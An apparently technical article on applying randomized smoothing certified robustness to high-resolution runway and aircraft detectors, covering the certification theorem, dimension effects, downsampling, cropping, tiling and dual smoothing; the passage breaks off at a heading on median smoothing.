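# Randomized smoothing for high-resolution runway and aircraft detectors

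## What randomized smoothing guarantees, and the aircraft cameras it would protect

Randomized smoothing makes a vision model's output provably stable under small changes to the image. It runs the model on many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise added to every pixel value, and combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. A short formula converts the vote into a distance within which no change to the image can alter the combined answer. The more lopsided the vote, the larger this distance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the formula that most later work uses.

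The guarantee of randomized smoothing was proved for classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes smoothing as a technique designed for classification. A camera on an aircraft needs a detector, which reports where something is as a box, a set of corner points or a position. The guarantee does not automatically apply to these outputs, and aircraft cameras produce much larger frames than the images on which researchers usually test smoothing.

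### Two jobs for an aircraft camera

Aircraft can already land themselves, but the systems are expensive to install and maintain and reduce the number of landings an airport can handle per hour, so crews use them only in bad weather. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) gives these drawbacks as a reason to develop camera-based landing and provides a dataset for the first step, finding the runway in the image. Most of the images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, including 14,433 for training. Another 103 come from real landing footage that the team labelled by hand.

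Synthetic LARD frames measure 2448 × 2648 pixels, or 2448 × 2048 after cropping 300 pixels from the top and bottom to remove a watermark. The real frames measure up to 3840 × 2160. Each label gives the pixel coordinates of the runway's four corners, and the vast majority of the boxes around those corners are larger than 25 × 25 pixels. A box of that size fills about one eight-thousandth of a cropped synthetic frame.

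*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to around 110,000 frames of 1024 × 1024 pixels and to airports with several runways. The frames cover the approach from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the threshold, the line where the landing surface begins. By simple geometry, with the 60-degree field of view in the paper's example scenario, the near edge of a runway 45 metres wide would span about 7 pixels at 6,000 metres and about 140 at 280 metres.

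In the same paper's three-stage design, a first network draws a box around the runway and the system crops the image to it. A second network then finds the corners and other key points, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position and attitude. The paper tests only the first stage. It scores detectors by average precision, which combines missed runways and false detections in one number between 0 and 1. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover. On clean images, with no noise or attacker, a YOLOv8 detector, from a widely used family of fast detection networks, scored 0.967 on runways inside the intended approach cone at a required IoU of 0.5, and 0.812 at 0.75.

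The second job is to see other aircraft in time to avoid them. Transponders help only if the other aircraft carries a working one, which leaves out balloons, rogue drones and some light aircraft. Amazon's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset* contains 4,943 flight sequences of about two minutes each, with more than 5.9 million images. AIcrowd's competition page for the dataset, *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, describes the frames as 2448 × 2048 pixels in 8-bit greyscale, recorded at ten per second. The labelled objects cover 4 to 1,000 pixels. The middle half of the distances to aircraft in planned encounters ranges from 600 to 2,000 metres. One pixel spans 0.48 milliradians, so an aircraft ten metres across would be about 21 pixels wide at 1,000 metres and 10 at 2,000.

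A detector has very little room for error on objects this small. One sample label on the competition page is a box of 6 × 6 pixels, and shifting it sideways by one pixel reduces its IoU with the original to 0.71. The competition's scoring rules enlarge the smallest boxes before comparing them, because plain IoU is so sensitive at that size.

*AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) kept the full resolution for the same reason. In a flight test with a Cessna 182, the system detected an intruder whose box was less than 15 pixels wide in a 2448 × 2048 frame. For each tracked object, it outputs a box, an identity, a velocity in the image, an estimated range and a time to closest approach. Smyers, Katz and colleagues built another benchmark for the task, AVOIDDS, with 72,000 photorealistic images of intruder aircraft.

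The other aircraft may also be on the runway. *Deep4Air* (2020) reports roughly 1,500 runway incursions in the United States over five years and describes a system that uses fixed airport cameras to find aircraft on runways and taxiways. There appears to be no public dataset showing the same scene from the cockpit of an approaching aircraft, so even the typical object size in this case is a guess.

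| Dataset | Frame in pixels | Values per frame | Object size | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARD, synthetic, after cropping | 2448 × 2048, colour | 15.0 million | mostly above 25 × 25 pixels | box or four corners of one runway |
| LARD 2.0 | 1024 × 1024, colour | 3.1 million | near edge about 7 to 140 pixels wide (calculated) | boxes for one or more runways |
| Airborne Object Tracking | 2448 × 2048, greyscale | 5.0 million | 4 to 1,000 pixels in area | boxes with confidence scores, optional tracks |

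The third column is the input dimension, *d*, which is height times width times colour channels. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

### Measuring a small change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image chosen to make a model err, and it is often too small for a person to notice. If the image is a list *x* of *d* pixel values, each scaled to between 0 and 1, the perturbation is a list δ of the same length, and the model receives *x* + δ. Two common measures of the size of δ are the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single value.

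The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same perturbations differently. Changing one value from black to white gives a norm of 1 in both. Changing a thousand values by 8 grey levels out of 255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.03 but an ℓ2 norm of 0.99. In general, changing *k* values by *e* each gives an ℓ2 norm of *e*√*k*, so a fixed ℓ2 limit spread over millions of values allows only a very small change to each.

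Guarantees for small-norm perturbations do not cover printed patches, such as a sheet with an adversarial pattern lying beside the runway, because patches change pixel values too much. A patch that shifts a thousand pixel values by half the full range has an ℓ2 norm of about 16, roughly thirty times the radius of 0.5 at which smoothing papers often report results.

### The theorem

Call the original network *f*, the base classifier. Add to each pixel value an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level, and write ε for the whole list of draws. The smoothed classifier *g* returns whichever class *f* is most likely to return for *x* + ε. Let *c*_A be that class, *p*_A the probability that *f* returns it, and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter states that *g* also returns *c*_A for *x*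 + δ, for every perturbation δ with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. R is the certified radius, and the certificate is the statement that the output stays the same inside it. Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network, but the theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of *p*_A and an upper bound in place of *p*_B.

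With only two classes, *p*_B equals 1 − *p*_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). If σ = 0.25 and *f* gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. An attacker could then change one pixel value by 148 grey levels, or a thousand values by fewer than 5 each, without changing the smoothed answer. At 90% agreement the radius drops to 0.32, and at 50% it is zero.

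Even when there are many classes, people often use the two-class formula, treating all the rival classes as one. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that this formula certifies nothing once *p*_A falls to one half or below, while the full formula still can if the remaining votes are spread over several classes. However, the full formula needs statistical bounds on several probabilities at once, which are harder to get right. The difference hardly arises for runways, because LARD 2.0 has one class and a question such as whether a given part of the frame contains a runway has two answers.

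The proof for two classes starts with a fixed perturbation δ and assumes only that *f* returns *c*_A with probability at least *p*_A when the noise is centred on *x*. To bound how low that probability can fall when the centre moves to *x* + δ, the proof uses the worst case, which is the *f* that meets this condition and has the lowest probability of returning *c*_A after the move.

Such a classifier should spend its *c*_A answers on points that were likely before the move and unlikely after it. For two Gaussians of equal spread, the ratio of the two likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of δ. The worst *f* therefore cuts the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and returns *c*_A on the side away from the attack. It is a linear classifier. (Cohen and colleagues reach this by an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best way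 to tell two distributions apart.)

The problem is now one-dimensional. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) standard deviations beyond the original centre. Moving the centre towards it by ‖δ‖, the length of δ, reduces that distance by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, so the worst classifier returns *c*_A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). In the example above, the worst classifier returns *c*_A with probability 63% under a perturbation of norm 0.5. At norm 0.6 the probability is 47%, so the majority class may change.

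The result is appealing because it holds for any function *f* that outputs a class, including a network of any size and design, and because it is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, there is some *f* with the same vote shares whose smoothed version changes its output class. Guaranteeing a larger radius therefore requires extra knowledge about the network. Delattre and colleagues add such knowledge by assuming a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

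### Which model the certificate covers

The theorem applies to *g*, not to *f*. *Position* (2025), a critical paper on certified robustness and security, likewise describes the method as recasting the model as a smoothed classifier and certifying that classifier. For aircraft cameras, the certificate covers the smoothed detector, which combines the original network's outputs under noise, but not the base detector, which is the original network itself.

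The guarantee covers only the smoothed detector. On a 224 × 224 colour image with σ = 0.25, the noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, so practically every noisy copy lies about that far from the clean image. The certified radius in the example was 0.58. The vote therefore doesn't test the base network on the clean image or on any image within 0.58 of it. A base detector could give the same answer on 99% of the noisy copies and still miss the runway in the clean frame, or lose it when one pixel changes. If an operator certified the smoothed detector on the ground and then ran the base network once per frame in flight to save time, the guarantee would not apply to the detector on board.

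The certificate guarantees that the smoothed detector's answer is the same throughout the ball around one particular image, but that answer can still be wrong. A detector that confidently mistakes a motorway for a runway can have a large certified radius. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to the next frame, which is a new image and needs its own vote.

### Prediction and certification

The exact vote shares cannot be computed, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They use one procedure to find the smoothed answer and another to certify it.

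Prediction determines only which class *g* returns. The procedure runs *f* on *n* noisy copies, counts the answers and tests whether the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain. It returns the leading class if so and abstains otherwise. The user chooses the failure probability α in advance, and the probability of returning a class other than the true answer of *g* is at most α. A modest *n* is often enough. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, prediction abstained on 12% of images at *n* = 100, 4% at 1,000 and 1% at 10,000. Each prediction took 0.15 seconds at *n* = 100.

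Certification must also produce a radius, which requires a reliable lower bound on *p*_A. The procedure first uses a small batch, 100 copies in the paper, to guess the leading class. It then draws a fresh batch of 100,000 copies and counts how often that class appears. A standard confidence bound for proportions converts the count into a value that lies below the true *p*_A with probability at least 1 − α. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A), computed with the bound in place of *p*_A. Otherwise it abstains. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019. Ordinary use still takes 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes (runs of the network on one image) per input, according to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*.

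An attacker can exploit abstention during an aircraft's approach. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation slightly inside the certified radius can push the vote close to an even split. The true answer of *g* stays the same, so the certificate holds, but a prediction from a limited number of copies will abstain most of the time. This lets the attacker choose when frames yield no runway detection. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying the smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin.

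### The level in 2019 and since

Certified accuracy at a radius *r*, the usual measure, is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least *r*. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with a smoothed classifier that labelled 67% of the images correctly when no certificate was required. The best certified accuracy was 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Smoothing was then the only certified defence shown to work on ImageNet at full resolution.

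Newer work reports better numbers than those. Delattre and colleagues claim higher robust accuracy from their assumption about the network and from tighter confidence intervals. The intervals are designed for problems with many classes, so a one-class runway detector would gain little from them.

Lin and colleagues claim stronger certified robustness than standard smoothing on ImageNet, with much less computation. Their method approximates the network near the image by a linear function, works out how noise would spread through that function to the class probabilities, and samples from the resulting distribution instead of running the network on thousands of noisy copies. They justify the certificate theoretically, but the confidence bound applies to samples from the approximation, and it transfers to the real network only as far as the approximation is good. A good linear approximation is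 hard to get when the noise is as large as smoothing requires. Standard smoothing is slower but gives a clearer guarantee for a safety case.

### What exists for runways and aircraft

No published study appears to have applied randomized smoothing to a runway detector or to a detector of other aircraft. *LARD 2.0* (March 2026) reviews earlier landing systems, runway datasets and robustness studies on LARD images, and lists no such study. Measured results for smoothing therefore have to come from general vision benchmarks.

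Aviation does have formal verification, which analyses a network's arithmetic to bound its output over a set of inputs. *VerifIoU* (2024) comes closest to a certified runway detector. It computes a lower bound on the IoU between the predicted box and the true one over all perturbations of a given kind, and one of its case studies follows a LARD approach frame by frame. Under a brightness perturbation of 0.002, the bound stayed high on some frames but fell to 0.34 on the worst. The low bounds occurred when the aircraft was too far from the runway. A low bound can result from a fragile network or a loose calculation, and the network here was a toy model, so the figure does not transfer to a detector of working size. Weaker bounds at a distance are still plausible, since a distant runway fills few pixels.

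Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, verify a network that steers the aircraft from camera images. They build a model of the camera's view into the network and break the landing problem into several simple statements about the network's inputs and outputs, the only kind existing tools can check. Kouvaros and colleagues, whose work Bougacha and colleagues summarise, verify networks that find the key points used to estimate the aircraft's position.

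Unlike smoothing, these methods provide a guarantee about the network deployed on the aircraft itself, one that requires no sampling and has no failure probability. But according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, most formal verification works only on models much smaller than those in practical use and depends heavily on the details of each architecture.

Other work on LARD images trains detectors on adversarial examples, which may make attacks harder but doesn't guarantee robustness to untested attacks. Zouzou and colleagues use conformal prediction to give YOLO-based runway detectors statistical uncertainty guarantees. This technique uses a detector's errors on a calibration set to choose margins for new images. Its standard guarantee holds on average for new images that resemble the calibration set, and an attacker who alters the frame breaks that condition.

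## What a certified radius means in a high-resolution frame

The certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A), depends on the noise level and on how often the noisy copies agree, but not on the size of the image. If 92.5% of the copies agree at σ = 0.25, R is 0.36, whether the image has 150,000 values or 15 million. For Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 norm, the radius does not fall as frames get larger, but the same radius allows a smaller change to each pixel value. Researchers often write that randomized smoothing suffers from a "curse of dimensionality", which is easy to misread as a claim that the radius itself falls.

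### One radius spread over more pixels

Changing all *d* values of an image by the same amount *e* gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of *e*√*d*, so the certificate covers it if *e* is below R/√*d*. No other perturbation with the same largest change has a greater ℓ2 norm, so R/√*d* is also the ℓ∞ radius that follows from the certificate. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) note this in their review, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*. Multiplying R/√*d* by 255 converts it to grey levels.

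| Colour frame | √*d* | Even change covered at R = 0.36 | R needed to cover one grey level everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 388 | 0.24 grey levels | 1.5 |
| 640 × 640 | 1,109 | 0.083 grey levels | 4.3 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 1,774 | 0.052 grey levels | 7.0 |
| 2448 × 2048 | 3,878 | 0.024 grey levels | 15.2 |

Values in an 8-bit image can change only by whole grey levels. A radius of 0.36 covers any attack that changes up to 8,427 values by one grey level each. This is one value in 18 in the smallest frame in the table and about one in 1,800 in the largest.

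A certificate that covers a change of one grey level everywhere in the 2448 × 2048 frame needs a radius of 15.2, which is very hard to certify by sampling. Even if all *n* noisy copies agree, the best lower bound on *p*_A is α^(1/*n*), which limits the radius to σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/*n*)). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the limit is 3.8σ, so σ would have to be about 4. Ten million copies would raise the limit only to 4.8σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a σ of 4 is four times the difference between black and white. The highest noise level that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet is 1.0, at which their smoothed classifier labelled only 44% of the images correctly.

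### Where dimension does enter

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known theoretical result on dimension. It concerns the ℓ*p* norms, which raise each absolute change to the power *p*, add up the results and take the *p*-th root. As *p* grows, the value approaches the ℓ∞ norm. For a broad class of noise distributions that act independently on each pixel value, the largest ℓ*p* radius that smoothing can certify falls in proportion to 1/*d*^(1/2 − 1/*p*) when *p* is above 2. The rate is 1/√*d* for ℓ∞, while for ℓ2 the exponent is zero and the dependence on *d* disappears.

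Adding the same small amount to every pixel barely changes any one pixel but is easy to detect in the average of the whole frame. Independent noise mostly cancels in that average, leaving a standard deviation of only σ/√*d*. A base classifier could depend only on average brightness and switch its answer a few multiples of σ/√*d* above the clean value. Nearly all noisy copies would then give the same answer, yet adding slightly more than those few multiples to every pixel would reverse the majority. The certificate uses only the vote shares, so it must allow for this classifier, and it can cover an even change of at most *c*σ/√*d*, where *c* depends on the vote. An even change *e* has ℓ*p* norm *e* × *d*^(1/*p*), so the certified ℓ*p* radius is at most *c*σ × *d*^(1/*p* − 1/2). Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity lands far from its mean, extends the argument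 beyond Gaussian noise.

Changing the type of noise would not stop the certified ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as the input dimension *d* grows. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that no smoothing scheme can certify an ℓ∞ radius larger than order 1/√*d* if its certificate uses only the probability of the correct class. Up to constants, Gaussian noise already has the best possible dependence on *d* for every ℓ*p* norm.

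Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, seem to go further and make the ℓ2 radius itself shrink. Their poster for the paper summarises the result as a radius that scales as 1/√*d*. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, repeat this reading and build a method on it. The bound applies to any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin:

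R < (5/√*d*) Ψ⁻¹(*p*_A / (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)).

Ψ(*r*) is the probability that the noise vector has an ℓ2 norm below *r*, so Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a length. For Gaussian noise, that length is close to σ√*d* unless the probability is very near 0 or 1, and the two factors of √*d* in the bound cancel. With *p*_A = 0.999, the right-hand side is 5.03σ for a 224 × 224 colour image and 5.00σ for a 2448 × 2048 one, while the certified radius is 3.09σ for both. The bound is therefore correct, but for a fixed σ it stays above the radius at every image size, so it does not force the radius to shrink as images get larger.

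The plotted curves fall because of the chosen noise level. Wu and colleagues, on their poster, and Xia and colleagues both plot the bound with σ = 1/√*d*, so the noise shrinks as the image grows. The published abstract is more careful and claims only a "constant multiplier" of order 1/√*d*. The poster's version for *p* above 2 has 5/*d*^(1 − 1/*p*) in front of the same Ψ⁻¹ term. Replacing that term with σ√*d* gives 5σ/*d*^(1/2 − 1/*p*), the same rate that Kumar and colleagues found, which supports this reading of the formula.

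Certificates can improve on these limits by using more than the vote share. Double sampling, which Kumari and colleagues review, also measures how the base classifier votes under a second, truncated noise distribution. Under certain assumptions about the classifier, the certified ℓ2 radius then grows in proportion to √*d*, which would keep the change per pixel constant. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves that another family of noise distributions gives better constants for the same growth rate. These results are for classifiers, not detectors, and the second round of sampling adds computation.

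### Why a larger image can tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues argue that σ, and with it the certified radius, can increase with image resolution because a larger image of the same scene remains recognisable under stronger noise. This is their response to the objection that a fixed radius means less in a larger image. In their example, a photograph of a hummingbird with noise at σ = 0.5, the bird is still easy to make out at 224 × 224 pixels but not at 56 × 56.

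They make the argument exact by averaging pixels. Divide the frame into blocks of *k* × *k* pixels and replace each block with its average, separately for each colour. If every original value carries independent noise with standard deviation *k*σ, the average of *k*² such values carries noise with standard deviation σ. A classifier that works at noise level σ on the small image therefore works equally well at *k*σ on the large one, once averaging becomes its first step. The theorem then gives a radius *k* times as large. (The paper proves the case *k* = 2, and the same steps work for any *k*.)

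Analyzing the attacker's perturbation gives the same answer. The square of a block's average is at most the sum of its squared values divided by *k*². Summing over all blocks shows that averaging divides the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation by at least *k*. It divides the norm by exactly *k* when the change is constant within each block, which is the attacker's best choice. Changes that cancel within each block, such as a fine checkerboard, disappear. A radius R on the small image is thus a radius of at least *k*R on the original. Software can average the frame once and add noise at level σ to the small image, which also reduces the compute for each forward pass.

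Averaging a 2448 × 2048 frame with *k* = 4 produces a 612 × 512 image. A radius of 0.36 in that image becomes 1.44 in the original frame and covers an even change of 0.095 grey levels instead of 0.024. This is no more than the small image allows, because *k*R/√*d* equals R divided by the square root of the small image's dimension. To cover a whole grey level at R = 0.36, *k* would have to be about 42, which would reduce the frame to 58 × 49 pixels.

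The gain also depends on how the software shrinks the image. Keeping one pixel from each block gives no gain, because the attacker can put the entire perturbation into the pixels that are kept. If no averaging filter is applied first, bilinear resizing uses only four neighbouring pixels for each output value, so the gain never exceeds 2, however much the image shrinks. Rounding the averages to whole grey levels can also remove the factor *k*. If an average lies just below a rounding boundary, raising one original pixel by one grey level can raise the rounded average by a full level, so the perturbation has the same norm before and after shrinking.

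The results that Xia and colleagues report for standard smoothing allow a rough check of this argument on real images, because they cover both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy was 42.4% at radius 0.50 on CIFAR-10 and 42.6% at radius 0.75 on ImageNet, so at nearly equal accuracy, the radius was only one and a half times as large for images seven times as wide. The comparison is uneven because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. The argument also requires the task to remain solvable after shrinking, and telling a thousand classes apart takes detail that a 32 × 32 image may not contain.

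### Distant runways and small aircraft have no spare pixels

The useful value of the averaging factor *k* depends on how many pixels the object fills. This example uses the LARD 2.0 geometry, with a 45-metre runway in a 1024 × 1024 frame. It assumes that a detector can only just detect the runway when the near edge is 7 pixels wide, and that the detector has a certified radius of 0.36 at that size. Both assumptions are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured either. Under these assumptions, *k* can rise as the aircraft approaches.

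| Distance to threshold | Width of near edge | Largest *k* | Radius in the original frame | Even change covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 7 pixels | 1 | 0.36 | 0.05 grey levels |
| 3,000 m | 13 pixels | 2 | 0.72 | 0.10 grey levels |
| 1,500 m | 27 pixels | 4 | 1.44 | 0.21 grey levels |
| 280 m | 140 pixels | 20 | 7.2 | 1.0 grey level |

Cohen and colleagues' reply therefore holds at the end of the approach but not at the start. Even at the end, shrinking the image reduces precision. At 280 metres and *k* = 20, the detector receives an image of only 51 × 51 pixels. An error of half a pixel in that image moves the runway edge by ten original pixels, or about three metres on the ground.

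An intruder that fills 10 × 10 pixels presents the same problem as the runway at 6,000 metres. Averaging with *k* = 2 would reduce it to 5 × 5 pixels, usually too few to recognise even the smallest labelled aircraft.

But an attacker has no reason to spread the change over the whole frame. If the change falls only on the 10 × 10 object, it affects 300 values in a colour image, and the same radius of 0.36 covers a change of 5.3 grey levels in each. In the greyscale frames of the Airborne Object Tracking dataset, the object has only 100 values, and the radius covers 9.2 grey levels in each. For a 25 × 25 pixel runway box in colour, it covers 2.1. These changes are much larger than the 0.024 grey levels covered when the change is spread over the whole frame, and they do not depend on the frame's size.

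A radius can even be too large for any method to certify correctly. Suppose the distant aircraft differs from the sky by 5 grey levels in each of its 300 values. Replacing it with sky is then a perturbation of norm 0.34. If the detector correctly reports nothing in an empty sky, its answer must change within that distance, so no method can correctly certify the detection at radius 0.36. A detector might still show high agreement under noise at this contrast, but only if it also reported aircraft that weren't there.

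The limit is tighter if the system must also certify that an empty sky is empty. Two images with different certified answers cannot have overlapping certified balls, so their radii add up to at most the distance between the images. For a greyscale aircraft of 10 × 10 pixels with a contrast of 20 grey levels, the distance between the sky with and without the aircraft is 0.78, so if the two radii are equal, each is at most 0.39. For an aircraft of 6 × 6 pixels at the same contrast, each is at most 0.24.

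More noise cannot raise these limits. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged and that the radius formula gives its exact distance to the decision boundary. A linear detector built for an aircraft of known position and appearance, with its boundary halfway between the images with and without it, therefore certifies exactly half the distance between those images at every σ. In the 10 × 10 example with σ = 0.25, this detector would be correct on 94% of noisy copies. Doubling σ would lower that percentage just enough to keep the radius at 0.39. A real detector will usually do worse because it has to search the whole frame, and noise could resemble an aircraft at any position.

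The relevant distance is the contrast multiplied by the square root of the number of values on the object. At a fixed contrast, it doubles when the object is twice as wide in pixels, whether because the camera has a higher resolution or the aircraft is twice as close. For these detectors, the number of pixels on the object is a better guide to the possible radius than the number in the frame.

### Cropping

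If most of the frame is irrelevant, it can be cropped away. A crop at a position fixed in advance keeps the guarantee, because the theorem places no conditions on the base function and cropping can be its first step. Removing pixels cannot increase the norm of a perturbation, so a radius certified on the crop also holds for the full frame, and changes outside the crop have no effect. With a fixed 640 × 640 crop from the 2448 × 2048 frame, R = 0.36 covers a uniform change of 0.083 grey levels over the whole frame, compared with 0.024 without the crop.

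In the LARD 2.0 design, a first network finds the runway and a second network works on the crop. Smoothing only the second network gives a certificate for changes to the pixels of that crop. But an attacker can make a small change to the frame that causes the first network to move its box, and even a small move can put the new crop outside the certified radius. Shifting a crop sideways by one pixel across a runway edge 100 pixels long, with a contrast of 50 grey levels, changes the cropped image by an ℓ2 norm of about 3.4, which is more than nine times the radius of 0.36.

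One solution is to treat both networks as a single base function. Each noisy copy of the full frame goes through the first network, the crop and the second network, and only the final outputs enter the vote. The certificate then covers the entire chain. But the first network must find the runway in every full-size noisy copy, and both networks must run on each one.

The two stages can also be certified separately. If the first stage chooses from a fixed list of crop windows, it is an ordinary classifier and can have its own certified radius. If the second stage has a certificate for the chosen window, the combined output stays the same for every perturbation smaller than both radii. The chance that either certificate is wrong is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. If the first stage outputs box coordinates instead, its certificate gives only a range of possible boxes, and the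 second stage would need a guarantee for every crop in that range.

Taking the crop from other instruments may be the simplest option. It can be computed from the aircraft's navigation data and a database of runway positions, so it does not depend on the current image. The averaging factor *k* in the approach example could come from the same data. Errors in the navigation data can still put the runway outside the crop, so the crop needs a margin. Taking the crop from a detection in the previous frame is less safe, because someone who can alter one frame can probably alter the one before it.

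Choosing the noise level σ from the image raises the same problem. *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that earlier methods that did this lacked a formal guarantee, because the standard theorem assumes the same σ before and after the attack. A valid certificate must account for the change in σ, and in high dimensions this forces σ to vary very slowly between neighbouring images.

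In the largest frame, σ must vary very slowly with the image for the guarantee to hold. The frame has 15 million values, so the noise has a typical norm of about 3,878σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ between draws. Raising σ by 0.1% raises the typical norm by 3.9σ, more than five standard deviations. The noisy copies made with the two values of σ then hardly overlap, so the vote on one set gives almost no information about the vote on the other. A system that estimates the distance to the runway from the image and adjusts σ to match would therefore lose its guarantee, while one that takes the distance from navigation data would keep it.

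### Tiling

Cutting the frame into fixed tiles and running the detector on each one keeps every pixel at full resolution and doesn't require knowing where the object is. Covering a 2448 × 2048 frame takes 16 overlapping tiles of 640 × 640 pixels. Each tile gets its own certificate, and all the tile outputs stay the same as long as the norm of the perturbation is below the smallest certified radius among them.

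Tiling also limits how much damage a stronger attack can do. If the tiles do not overlap and each has a radius of at least R, changing the outputs of *m* tiles requires a perturbation with a norm of at least R√*m*. At R = 0.36, an attack with a norm below 0.72 can change the outputs of at most three tiles. Overlap weakens this bound because one altered pixel can count in several tiles. If a pixel can lie in up to four tiles, the same attack could affect up to 15. Some overlap is still necessary, since an aircraft on a boundary would otherwise be cut in two.

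The failure probabilities of the tiles also add up. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 16 is wrong can be as high as 1.6%. To keep the total at 0.1%, each tile must use α = 0.0000625. With 100,000 copies in full agreement, this stricter α lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.73σ. Tiling does not ease the contrast limit, because the intruder covers the same 100 pixels in a tile as in the frame.

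### Dual randomized smoothing

Xia and colleagues propose dual randomized smoothing to counter the effect of dimension. They divide the image into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. One sub-image keeps the two pixels on one diagonal of each block, and the other sub-image keeps the remaining two. Each sub-image gets its own noise and its own classifier, and the smoothed answer is the class with the highest sum of the two probabilities. If the two classifiers return the leading class with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the certified radius is

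R = (σ/√2) (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) + Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

An attacker has to reduce the combined vote of two classifiers that share no pixels, so the norms of the changes to the two sub-images must add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) + Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)). The overall ℓ2 norm is smallest when the change is split equally, which gives a certified radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) + Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))/√2. When both probabilities equal *p*, this is √2 times the standard radius at the same σ and *p*.

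On ImageNet, with ordinary training on noisy images, the new method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 48.4% to 52.0%. With a diffusion model, a generative network that can remove noise from images, it raised accuracy from 46.2% to 53.4%. The tests used every hundredth ImageNet image, so the first gain is 18 images if the sample had 500. The best results also depend on choosing between two sets of noise levels for the new method. With the lower set and ordinary training, its certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was 25.4%, compared with 28.4% for standard smoothing.

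At radius 2.0, standard smoothing scores zero and dual smoothing scores 21.0%. Standard smoothing scores zero because its runs used a σ of at most 0.50, and 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 1.9 at that level. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 19% at radius 2.0 with standard smoothing by raising σ to 1.0.

Xia and colleagues also describe their upper bound as falling more slowly with dimension, at a rate of 1/√*m* + 1/√*n*, where *m* and *n* here are the sizes of the two sub-images. With two equal halves, this is 2√2/√*d*, which still falls as 1/√*d*, but with a larger constant. Once the Ψ⁻¹ term is included, neither bound falls with dimension for a fixed σ. The bound is about 7.1σ for dual smoothing and 5σ for standard smoothing, so the advantage is a factor of √2 at every image size.

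Whether a detector would benefit from dual smoothing depends on how much information each half of the image contains on its own. Neighbouring pixels in ImageNet photographs are largely redundant. At σ = 0.25, accuracy without a certificate was 67.6% with dual smoothing and 67.0% with the standard method. At σ = 0.50, it was 54.0% with dual smoothing and 57.2% with the standard method.

A 10 × 10 intruder has only 50 pixels in each sub-image. For the ideal linear detector described earlier, halving the pixels divides the distance between "aircraft" and "empty sky" by √2 in each sub-image. This lowers Φ⁻¹(*p*) by the same factor and cancels the gain exactly, so the radius is again half the original distance. Dual smoothing can still help a real network that makes poor use of the full image under noise, but it cannot add information that the object's pixels lack. It also needs two forward passes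 for each sample, and the paper tests it only on classification. Adding up class probabilities gives a label, but a runway or aircraft detector would need a different rule to combine two sets of boxes.

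## Certifying bounding boxes with median smoothing

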